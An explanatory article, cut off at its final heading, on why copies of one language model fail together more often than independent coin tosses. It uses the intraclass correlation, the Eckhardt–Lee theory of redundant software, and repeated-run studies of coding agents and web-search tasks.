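# Whether random sampling makes copies of one language model fail independently

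## How a language model produces different answers to the same prompt

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People use these models as chat assistants, programming tools and agents, which are programs in which a model searches, edits files or calls other software over many steps. Sending the same prompt to a model twice usually produces two different answers, mainly because the software deliberately uses chance when it turns the network's calculations into words. Treating repeated attempts at a task like coin tosses, where one failure has no bearing on the next, is right in one sense and badly wrong in another, and the mechanism explains why.

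### From scores to words

Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain in a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. From all the text so far, the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

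pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is the probability that it comes next, and T is the temperature, a positive number that a developer or user can usually set. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case, a customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Three temperatures give these probabilities, in rounded percentages:

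| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Temperature changes how far the probability spreads beyond the top token, but not the scores or the ranking of the four options. As T falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches one. The limiting case is greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so programs that offer this setting usually decode greedily. Outputs can still vary a little because of how servers do the arithmetic.

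Greedy decoding tends to produce flat text that falls into loops, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Chat systems therefore normally draw the next token at random, often after discarding the least probable candidates. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, where each token has a segment as long as its probability. The token whose segment the dart hits comes next. The network sets the lengths of the segments before the throw. Where the dart lands is a random number that carries no information about language and is independent of all earlier throws.

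The software then appends the chosen token to the text, the network computes new scores from the longer text, and the software randomly draws another token. Small differences grow quickly because every later score depends on the tokens already chosen. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at each step, the chance that ten draws in a row all select the most likely token is 0.45 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 2,900. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of just 20 tokens, so two long answers will seldom match word for word.

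Two answers to an arithmetic problem can have no sentence in common and still arrive at the same wrong number. A small difference in wording can also change the result. In the customer-support example, a single different token makes the agent escalate a case instead of looking up an order. How much two texts differ is therefore a poor guide to whether both will fail, and varied wording is not evidence that the answers' errors are unrelated.

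### What copies share and what differs between them

Here, a copy means a separately running instance of a model with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine every score. Commercial services run many copies. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in April 2024 that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging model file and run exactly the same software. He was answering complaints that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison reposted. Any gap or error that training left in that file is therefore present on every server.

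Copies often share instructions too. A business that builds a product on a model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's message. One instance of Claude can also direct others as subagents, a case covered in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. If the directing instance misstates the task, every subagent that gets the same instructions starts from the same mistake.

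When two copies receive exactly the same text, almost the only thing that can still differ is the random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal make this precise by induction. If two copies have the same weights, the same text and the same stream of random numbers, and the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, both compute the same probabilities. The same random number then picks the same token, which both append, so their texts are still identical at the next step. This repeats at every step, so the copies write identical answers. Software can make the random numbers match by giving both copies the same seed, the starting value from which a deterministic algorithm generates them. In ordinary use the seeds differ and the answers diverge.

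Running two copies side by side is therefore statistically the same as running one copy twice, as long as the second run keeps no memory of the first. The second copy adds new random draws but no new knowledge or judgement.

### Two meanings of independence

A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task, from prompt to scored outcome. The input is everything the model receives before it starts: the task, its wording and the rest of the context. A run fails when its outcome doesn't meet the scorer's standard, for instance because the answer is wrong, the code breaks a test or the agent issues a refund it should have refused. Each input has a failure probability, θ, which is the share of runs that would fail if someone ran that same input indefinitely.

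Let A be the event that one run fails and B the event that another does. Probability theory counts A and B as independent when

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B)

or, put another way, when learning that A happened leaves the probability of B where it was. Whether two runs meet this condition depends on what one already knows when the first result comes in, and in particular on whether one knows the input.

For a fixed input, each run's outcome depends only on its own random numbers, which are independent of the other run's. If each run fails with probability θ on that input, both fail with probability θ × θ, which satisfies the formula for independence. This is conditional independence, meaning independence once the input is given. It follows from the way sampling works, provided that the runs do not communicate and that nothing else in their surroundings changes for both at once.

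People seldom know θ for a particular input. They usually have only an average, such as the share of a benchmark's questions that a model gets wrong. Suppose a model always fails one prompt and never fails another, and a user is equally likely to send either. The model fails half the time on average. Now suppose the user sends the same prompt to two copies. If their failures were independent, both would fail a quarter of the time. Instead, both fail half the time, because the prompt determines the outcome and the copies always fail or succeed together.

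Neither copy influences the other. The first failure shows which prompt the user sent, and the second copy fails on that prompt too. Someone who already knew the prompt would learn nothing from the first failure. For each prompt, the probability that both copies fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities (1 = 1 × 1 on the bad prompt, 0 = 0 × 0 on the good one). The runs are therefore independent once the prompt is fixed, but completely dependent when the prompt could be either one.

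Real models are rarely so clear-cut, but the effect can occur even when neither success nor failure on a prompt is certain. Each of the three models below fails half the time on average over two equally likely prompts, and they differ only in how their failures are split between the prompts.

| θ on the first prompt | θ on the second prompt | Two copies both fail | Ten copies all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
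| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the top row, copies fail like independent coin tosses, which happens only when every input is equally hard. As the two failure probabilities move apart, joint failures become more common even though the average failure rate stays the same. The increase depends on the variance of θ across inputs. The gap between the rows also widens as copies are added. Ten copies all fail nearly 180 times as often in the middle row as in the top row. The failures are correlated because the copies share an input. If each copy received its own prompt, chosen independently at random, two copies of any of these models would both fail a quarter of the time.

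### The same problem in engineering

Engineers who add spare parts for safety call this common-mode failure. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the failure of two or more components in the same manner because of a single event or cause. The first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, ended in one. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one on standby in case the other broke. An unprotected number conversion in that software failed under the conditions of the flight, both units shut down almost simultaneously, and the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The board traced the rule that made the units shut down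 to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults. An identical spare protects against a part wearing out by chance, but not against a design flaw that both parts share. Copies of a language model lie somewhere between these two cases, because their draws are random but they share everything that shapes the odds.

### Why it matters for retrying, voting and testing

The simplest way to use repeated runs is to retry. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models many attempts at the same problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On a set of real software bugs, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 29.6% with five. If every attempt at every bug had the same 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58%. The model needed 250 attempts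 per bug to reach 56%. Brown and colleagues describe the attempts as independent, which is accurate for any one bug. Repeated attempts solved fewer bugs than this calculation predicts because some bugs were harder than others. The early attempts solved the easy ones, and most of the later attempts were spent on bugs that the model nearly always failed to fix.

Retrying also requires a way to recognise a correct answer, such as a test that the code must pass. Where none exists, people often use majority voting, which takes the most common answer among the copies. This removes wrong answers that only a few copies give. But if the model's most frequent answer to a question is wrong, adding copies makes the vote more likely to select it. Brown and colleagues tested a small Llama 3 model on competition mathematics problems. When they raised the number of samples from 100 to 10,000, the share of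 problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tested methods for choosing a final answer without an answer key, including majority voting, and the share of problems that the best of these got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The same arithmetic applies when copies are not deployed for redundancy. When thousands of customers send similar requests to copies of one model, a flaw triggered by that kind of request will affect many of them. Anthropic gives this as one reason Claude should be slow to take drastic action on its own judgement, since the model operates at scale and its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations".

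The same problem is harder to notice in testing. A hundred successful runs of one prompt are strong evidence about that prompt, but testers can mistake them for strong evidence about the model as a whole. The model in the earlier example always fails one prompt and never fails the other. A tester who happens to pick the second prompt and runs it a hundred times will record a hundred successes, even though the model fails half of the prompts its users send.

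## What probability theory says about copies given the same input

The two-prompt models in the last section are special cases of a formula that covers any number of inputs and any mix of difficulty. Let X be a random input from the tasks that users send, and let θ(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x. Let μ be the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. This is the ordinary failure rate, such as the share of wrong answers on a benchmark.

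### Two copies, one input

Suppose a user picks a random input and sends it to two copies. If that input is x, each copy fails with probability θ(x). Their random draws are independent, so the probability that both fail is the product:

P(both fail | X = x) = θ(x)²

The vertical bar means "given that". Before anyone knows which input will come up, the probability is the average of this square over all inputs. With E standing for the average,

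P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²]

The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. By definition it is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − μ². Rearranging the definition gives the central result:

P(both fail) = μ² + Var(θ)

Treating the copies as independent gives μ² and leaves out Var(θ). This variance is zero if θ is the same for every input that can occur, and positive otherwise. So two copies fail independently overall only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise they fail together more often than independence predicts. For the earlier model that failed 90% of the time on one prompt and 10% on the other, μ is 0.5 and Var(θ) is 0.16, so the probability that both copies fail is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, as in the table.

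Dividing by μ gives the probability that the second copy fails once the first has failed:

P(second fails | first fails) = μ + Var(θ)/μ

The failure probability rises above μ because hard inputs cause more than their share of failures, so an input that has just caused a failure is probably harder than average.

### The intraclass correlation

To measure how strongly two copies are tied together, let Y be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The variance of Y is μ(1 − μ). A standard theorem, the law of total variance, splits it in two:

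Var(Y) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]

Var(θ) is the input-driven variance, which arises because some inputs are harder than others. E[θ(1 − θ)] is the sampling variance, which comes from random decoding on a fixed input. An input with θ = 0.5 contributes the most sampling variance, and an input on which the model always or never fails contributes none. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same split to language models and calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. Wang points out that language models are unusual because researchers can observe the sampling part directly. A model can answer a question again from the same state, without the memory of the first attempt that a person would have.

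The correlation between two outcomes is their covariance divided by their variance. The covariance of two copies' failures is P(both fail) − μ², which the central result shows to be Var(θ). Hence

ρ = Var(θ) / (μ(1 − μ))

Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between inputs. It is 0 when every input is equally hard and 1 when the model always fails on some inputs and never fails on the rest. Two copies both fail with probability μ² + ρμ(1 − μ), and if one copy fails, the other also fails with probability μ + ρ(1 − μ).

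The same reasoning covers larger numbers of copies. All k copies fail with probability E[θᵏ], so pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 1 − E[θᵏ]. All k succeed with probability

pass^k = E[(1 − θ)ᵏ]

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), which tests agents that book travel and handle customer requests, states that pass^k equals the single-run success rate to the power k if runs are independent. This is correct for a single task. Over tasks of unequal difficulty, the average pass^k for two or more runs is higher than the average success rate to the power k, even if the runs on each task are independent.

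### A worked example

To put numbers on these formulas, one has to assume how θ varies from input to input. A common choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Combining it with independent runs on each input gives the beta-binomial model, in which

μ = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

If a model fails 10% of the time on average and ρ = 0.75, the formulas give α = 1/30 and β = 3/10. Because both parameters are below 1, the curve is highest at its two ends. The model fails less than 10% of the time on about 85% of inputs, more than 90% of the time on about 5%, and at rates in between on about 10%.

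In the beta-binomial model, if j copies have all failed on an input, the next one fails with probability (α + j)/(α + β + j). The first copy fails 10% of the time, the second fails 77.5% of the time if the first has failed, and the third fails 87.1% of the time if the first two have failed. The probability that all three fail is the product of these numbers. The rule for successes is the same, except that β replaces α in the numerator and j counts successes.

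| Outcome when μ = 0.1 | If copies failed independently | Same input, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies both fail | 1% | 7.75% |
| Three copies all fail | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| Ten copies all fail | 0.00000001% | 4.6% |
| A retry after a failure also fails | 10% | 77.5% |
| Three copies all succeed | 72.9% | 86.5% |
| Ten copies all succeed | 34.9% | 83.0% |

If copies failed independently, one retry would succeed on 90% of failed tasks, but here it succeeds on 22.5%. A third copy helps even less, because the inputs on which two copies have already failed are mostly ones that the model nearly always gets wrong.

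The same correlation raises the chance that every copy succeeds. Three copies average 0.3 failures per input in both columns, but correlation concentrates the failures on fewer inputs, so more inputs have none. Correlation therefore helps a user who needs every copy to succeed, although it hurts one who needs at least one success. The benefit applies only to repeated runs of one input. An agent that must complete ten unrelated subtasks faces ten different inputs. If it fails on each with the same 10% average probability, it completes all ten only 34.9% of the time.

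A ρ of 0.75 is realistic for some tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured a median of 0.74 on programming problems. The beta curve is a more questionable assumption. The two-copy figures in the table depend only on μ and ρ, but the figures for three or more copies also depend on the shape of the distribution. Two other models with the same μ and ρ show how much:

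| How difficulty varies | Two copies both fail | Three copies all fail | Ten copies all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% of inputs fail 77.5% of the time, the rest never | 7.75% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Beta distribution | 7.75% | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| 7.7% of inputs always fail, the rest fail 2.5% of the time | 7.75% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

In the top row, retrying eventually solves almost everything, while in the bottom row it stops helping after two or three attempts. A measured ρ is therefore enough to predict the effect of one retry, but not of ten. Fitting a beta curve to the data doesn't reliably predict the effect of ten either because, as Zhou and colleagues caution, the fit is sensitive when α and β are far below 1.

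### Where the result comes from

The mathematics predates language models. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control systems, more reliable by having several teams write separate programs to one specification and putting the programs' outputs to a vote. This method, called N-version programming, was meant to prevent identical software from failing identically, as it later did on Ariane 5. The engineers argued that the programs would fail independently if the teams never spoke to one another.

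Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, showed that this doesn't follow. They imagined a population of all the programs that programmers might write to a specification, and defined θ(x) as the share of that population that fails on input x. Choosing two programs at random and running both on one random input gives the equations above. In their model, the randomness comes from which program gets written, because a finished program normally gives the same result every time it runs on the same input. A language model makes new random choices on each run, so a single run corresponds to a whole program in their theory.

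Eckhardt and Lee's illustration, a pair of coins whose chance of landing tails depends on a randomly chosen condition, works like the two-prompt models. They also warned against assuming that programs that rarely fail must fail independently. In one of their hypothetical examples, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. The average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. These figures imply a ρ of only about 0.03, yet two programs fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts. This happens because correlation multiplies the joint failure probability by 1 + ρ(1 − μ)/μ, which is large when μ is small. A correlation that barely changes the chance of joint failure for a model that fails a third of the time can therefore account for most of that chance for a model that fails once in a thousand tasks.

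Experiments support the theory. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), describes the best-known one, published in 1986. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases and found overwhelming evidence against independence. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screening. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which is the kind of variation in difficulty the theory requires.

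Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, for example in different languages or with different kinds of testing. Each method has its own failure probabilities, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and its own average, μ_A and μ_B. One program from each method gives

P(both fail) = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

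The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, joint failures are rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently. Suppose method A fails 90% of the time on one prompt and 10% on another, and method B does the reverse. Each fails half the time on average, but they fail together only 9% of the time, compared with 25% under independence.

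Such a reversal is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues know of a negative correlation in only one experiment, a rather contrived one in which researchers had planted errors in the programs. They add that diversity has a drawback if the second method is worse than the first, because a good program and a poor one can fail together more often than two good programs, even if the poor one fails mostly on different inputs.

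When two copies of one language model get the same input, A and B are identical, so the covariance is the variance of θ, which can't be negative. Extra random draws don't change it. To lower the correlation, a user has to change something that affects θ, such as the model, the instructions or the information in the prompt.

### Question, wording and sampling

Changing the wording is the cheapest such change, and how much it can help depends on where the input-driven variance comes from. An input consists of a question and a particular way of putting it. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a test of how models cope with typos, paraphrases and odd formatting, separate the two by applying the law of total variance twice. Let θ(q, w) be the failure probability of question q in wording w, and let θ̄(q) be its average over all wordings of that question. Then

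Var(Y) = Var(θ̄) + E[variance of θ between wordings of one question] + E[θ(1 − θ)]

The three terms are the variance due to questions, to wordings and to sampling. A user can work out from each term what a particular change to the setup could achieve. Copies given the same question and wording share the variance due to both. If each copy gets its own random wording, they share only the variance due to questions. We can extend the worked example by supposing that questions account for 65% of the total variance, wordings for 10% and sampling for 25%.

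| What two copies share | Correlation | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Question and wording | 0.75 | 7.75% |
| Question only | 0.65 | 6.85% |
| Neither | 0 | 1% |

With these invented shares, rewording barely helps. If the shares for questions and wordings were swapped, giving each copy its own wording would cut joint failures from 7.75% to 1.9%. Only experiments can show which case is closer to the truth, and separating all three terms requires several wordings of each question and several runs of each wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so their wording term includes any randomness in decoding, and they treat that term as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

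The wording term combines two effects. One set of instructions may be worse than another on every question, or it may help on some questions and hurt on others. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) fits a statistical model with a separate term for each effect. Separating them matters because copies that work on unrelated questions often share their instructions. For agents, Messing counts the surrounding software as part of the wording, including the system prompt and the tools the agent can use.

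### Copies that receive different inputs

Now suppose each copy gets its own independently chosen input, X₁ for one and X₂ for the other. Because the inputs are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

P(both fail) = E[θ(X₁)θ(X₂)] = E[θ(X₁)] × E[θ(X₂)] = μ²

So if the model and its average failure rate are fixed and the inputs are independent, shared weights alone don't make failures correlated, however much the inputs vary in difficulty. In practice, either condition can fail to hold.

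People who deploy a new model don't know its failure rate μ exactly. Suppose a company thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 2% or on 18% of its tasks. The average is 10%, but the probability that two copies both fail on two unrelated tasks is (0.02² + 0.18²)/2, or 1.64%, instead of 1%. After one failure, the company should raise its estimate of the chance of failure on the next unrelated task to 16.4%, because the failure is evidence that it has the worse model. The calculation is the same as before, except that the uncertain thing both runs share is now the model instead of the input. Littlewood and Miller describe this symmetry in Eckhardt and Lee's theory as a precise duality between the choice of input and the choice of program. As with the prompt, someone who already knew the model's true failure rate would learn nothing from the first failure about the chance of the next.

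Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive independently of one another. Littlewood and colleagues find this reasonable for a nuclear reactor's protection system, where emergencies are likely to be months apart. It is less plausible for thousands of requests that reach a language model in the same hour, since many may contain the same news story, data error or malicious text. Suppose a model fails 5% of its tasks on nine days out of ten. On the tenth day, a faulty data feed puts a misleading figure into every task, and the failure rate rises to 55%. The average failure rate is 10%, but two copies working on different tasks on the same day both fail 3.25% of the time, more than three times the 1% expected if they failed independently.

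The data error causes correlation because it reaches many inputs at once. If the same misleading figure appeared in one task in ten at random, independently of the others, it would raise the failure rate, but one copy's failure would not change the probability that another fails. A system prompt that every copy receives can cause correlation in the same way as the bad data feed. If the people who wrote it don't know whether it contains a harmful instruction, a failure on one task is a reason to expect failures on others, even when the tasks share only the prompt.

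### What can break independence on a fixed input

Everything so far assumes that two runs on the same input fail independently, each with probability θ. Random decoding normally guarantees this, but the software around a model can make it untrue.

Two copies with identical text, seeds and arithmetic write identical answers, as the induction by Hydari and Iqbal showed, so both fail with probability θ instead of θ². Runs can share a seed by accident. According to its documentation, vLLM, a widely used program for running models on one's own servers, currently sets the seed to 0 by default so that results stay consistent between launches, even at temperatures above zero. A tester who restarts the program for every repetition may therefore collect the same draws each time and wrongly conclude that the model is very consistent. The tester could not detect this from the average failure rate because,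 as Wang observes, fixing the seed leaves the expected score unchanged.

Stored responses have the same effect. To save money, testing software often stores a model's response and reuses it when the same request comes again. Inspect, the testing framework of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can store responses and by default keeps them for a week. It labels each stored response with its repetition number, so that a second repetition gets a new response rather than counting the stored one as a fresh run.

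Changes on the provider's side are harder to see. A company may update the software behind a model, or its servers may be so busy that runs hit a time limit. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), a study that collected 12,000 responses about alternative uses for plastic bottles, could not separate the effects of server load and version changes from sampling noise. Such factors make θ vary over time. Suppose an input fails 5% of the time under one version and 45% under another, and each version is in use on half of all days. A user who doesn't know which version is running will see two runs on the same day both fail 10.25% of the time, compared with 6.25% if the runs were independent with the same average failure rate of 25%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that stored answers or drift in the service would violate their model. They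 sent all five runs of each problem in one batch and did not know the order in which the provider processed them, so their checks could not have detected drift over time.

Finally, agents can change the environment in which other agents work. In Gupta's tests, the agents book flights, place orders and close support tickets, and each action alters a stored record. If two copies work on the same live record and both try to book the last seat on a flight, one copy's success causes the other's failure, so their outcomes are negatively correlated. Shared limits on how often agents may call a service usually make outcomes positively correlated, because a burst of calls from one copy can use up the allowance and make every copy fail at once. Testers can prevent both effects by resetting the environment before each run, but a business whose agents all work on one live booking system can't.

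## Studies that repeat the same task many times

A model's failure rate μ and its intraclass correlation ρ determine how often two copies fail together on the same input. Researchers can only measure ρ by experiment. They give a model the same tasks several times, score each run as a pass or a failure, and compare how much outcomes vary between runs of one task with how much they vary overall.

The results are easiest to read in terms of disagreement, which here means that one run of a task passes and another fails. On an input with failure probability θ, two runs disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so the average disagreement rate is twice the sampling variance. If runs were independent overall, the rate would be 2μ(1 − μ). Comparing the two gives the ICC:

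ρ = 1 − (actual disagreement rate) / (disagreement rate under independence)

If a model fails 40% of its runs, for example, two independent runs would have different outcomes 48% of the time. If two runs actually differ 12% of the time, the correlation between runs (ρ) is 0.75.

### Programming problems

Zhou and colleagues took the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, in March 2026 and gave them to 16 models. Each model wrote five Python solutions per problem under a detailed prompt and five more under a shorter one, at a temperature of 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it. A run passed only if LeetCode's own judge accepted the solution. They excluded one problem because GPT-4.1 returned no response to it under one prompt, which left 99 problems and 15,840 scored runs.

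Under the detailed prompt, ICCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. These figures leave out two models whose settings differed from the rest. Averaged over all 16, the five runs either all passed or all failed on 79.7% of problems. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Runs that fail | Two runs disagree | Disagreement under independence | Second run fails after a first failure | ICC |
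|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 65.3% | 2.2% | 45.3% | 98.3% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.4% | 10.9% | 48.2% | 86.5% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.9% | 17.4% | 49.7% | 81.1% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.8% | 12.7% | 30.5% | 66.1% | 0.59 |

The three middle columns are calculated from the pass rates and sampling variances that Zhou and colleagues report. Their ICCs include a small correction for the limited number of problems, so they can differ by 0.01 from the values given by the formula above. Even Gemini 3 Flash, which has the lowest ICC of the 14 models, is three and a half times as likely to fail a problem if it has failed that problem before.

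The share of problems with the same outcome in all five runs overstates the share that the model always passes or always fails. For example, a model that fails a problem 10% of the time will still pass it five times in a row 59% of the time.

The share of tasks with unanimous outcomes doesn't determine the ICC either. Suppose a small agent attempts each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solves 83 of them, always solves 10 and sometimes solves 35, so outcomes are unanimous on 73% of tasks. The ICC is about 0.5 if the agent solves each of the 35 mixed tasks in three of its eight runs, but about 0.84 if it solves each of them in seven.

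Zhou and colleagues also checked whether runs on the same problem influenced each other. They numbered the five requests for each problem and found that, under the detailed prompt, pass rates differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between request numbers. On problems where some runs passed and others failed, runs with neighbouring numbers agreed no more often than other pairs. Both results fit conditional independence. Neither check would detect stored answers, but stored answers would push the ICC towards 1, and only Qwen-Turbo's ICC is close to 1.

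The judge also adds some noise. About 7% of runs exceeded the time limit, and identical code can pass on one submission and time out on the next. Such cases count as sampling variance here, so they lower the measured ICC.

High ICCs also make it easy to misstate how precise a test score is. A tester who runs each of 99 problems five times may pool the results as 495 independent trials. For GPT-4.1, this gives a 95% confidence interval 8.6 percentage points wide. That is too narrow for estimating performance on new problems of the same kind, where the interval should be 18.2 points wide because the sample contains only 99 problems. It is too wide for estimating performance on these 99 problems alone, where 4.1 points is enough because the choice of problems adds no uncertainty. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for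 the fixed set. Even unlimited runs per problem would narrow the median model's interval for new problems by only 14% compared with a single run.

### Coding agents

The largest collection of repeated runs gives little sign that luck matters more for agents than for models that write one answer, even though an agent works through many steps, each with its own random draws. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents to resolve reported issues in real software projects. An attempt succeeded if the changed code passed the project's tests. The recordings cover four combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software through which the model reads files, edits code and runs tests. The ICCs were 0.713, 0.768, 0.797 and 0.815, close to the median for single answers to LeetCode problems.

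Tasks that were hard in one framework also tended to be hard in another. Two of the four combinations used the same model, Qwen3.5, in different frameworks, and they shared 7,102 tasks. The model solved 47% of these in one framework and 33% in the other, but it tended to succeed most often on the same tasks in both, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to know whether a monitor could detect early that an attempt would fail and stop it. They trained several monitors on the record of an attempt's first steps. Some counted actions such as file views, edits and tests, one used a numerical summary of the opening text, and one was a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. To score a monitor, they took pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, and measured how often the monitor rated the successful one higher. This score is called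 the within-task AUC, and random guessing would score 0.50.

After 20,000 tokens, the monitors scored about 0.50. By then, in the largest of the four sets, 88% of the attempts still running had run a test and 33% had edited code. Predicting success across different tasks was far easier. For tasks in the same set with at least four attempts, the researchers scored each attempt only by how often other attempts at its task had succeeded. When they compared attempts across all of these tasks, this method ranked successes above failures 97% of the time. It can't distinguish between two attempts at the same task because it gives both the same score.

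The AUC measures how well the monitors predict an attempt's outcome from its own early steps. It doesn't establish that the remaining variation is pure chance, or that attempts at one task fail independently. Attempts are independent if the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. Suppose an agent opens the wrong file at its third step because of an unlucky draw and never recovers. A monitor could predict that failure, yet the attempt would still be independent of all other attempts at the task.

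In the largest set, the within-task AUC rose to 0.52 after 30,000 tokens, 0.54 after 40,000 and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of attempts were still running. At the end of the run, the overlap between the agent's edits and the real fix gave an AUC of 0.62. Successful and failed attempts therefore do differ, but the differences appear late or in details that these monitors missed. The small language model could take only 4,096 tokens of input, and no monitor had access to the agent's internal calculations, so a better monitor might detect a difference earlier.

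These numbers support continuing an attempt rather than giving up on it. Srinivasan and colleagues used the recordings to simulate stopping some attempts after 20,000 tokens and starting afresh, within a total budget of 75,000. In all 56 versions they tried, letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens. A fresh attempt uses the same model on the same task, with less budget left.

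### Questions that need a web search

ICCs vary more widely outside programming. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 165 GAIA questions, which call for reasoning, calculation and the use of tools, and on a random sample of 50 FRAMES questions, which require facts from several documents. The GAIA questions had three levels of difficulty, and most models answered each question in both sets 64 times. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, compare as follows, with disagreement rates calculated from the variances reported in the paper.

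| Test | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
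| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

GPT-5 is more accurate than GPT-4o everywhere, but its ICC is higher on all three levels of GAIA and lower on FRAMES. A more capable model's failures are therefore not reliably more or less correlated. On FRAMES, retrying after one failure succeeds about 39% of the time with GPT-5, compared with 17% with GPT-4o.

Two runs of GPT-5 on a GAIA level 3 question disagree about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent on these questions, because they read its higher ICC as a sign of more consistent behaviour. GPT-4o's runs seldom disagree because nearly all of them fail. Its low ICC means that chance accounts for most of the variance in its results, but that variance is small. Two GPT-4o runs both fail on about 89% of these questions, compared with the 87% expected if runs failed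 independently.

These ICCs are less exact than their three decimal places suggest. The hardest level of GAIA has only 26 questions. Outcomes can also vary for reasons other than random decoding, because runs longer than two minutes counted as failures, search results can change between runs, and another model, o4-mini, graded the answers.

The measured ICC also depends on the number of runs per question. On GAIA level 3, GPT-4o's ICC fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. Most of this fall comes from the method of calculation. With few runs, a question's average score is partly luck, and Mustahsan and colleagues count the resulting differences between questions as differences in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues subtract the part due to luck. The two methods give nearly the same answer with 64 runs, but with two or four, the uncorrected method makes runs look more alike than they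 are.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

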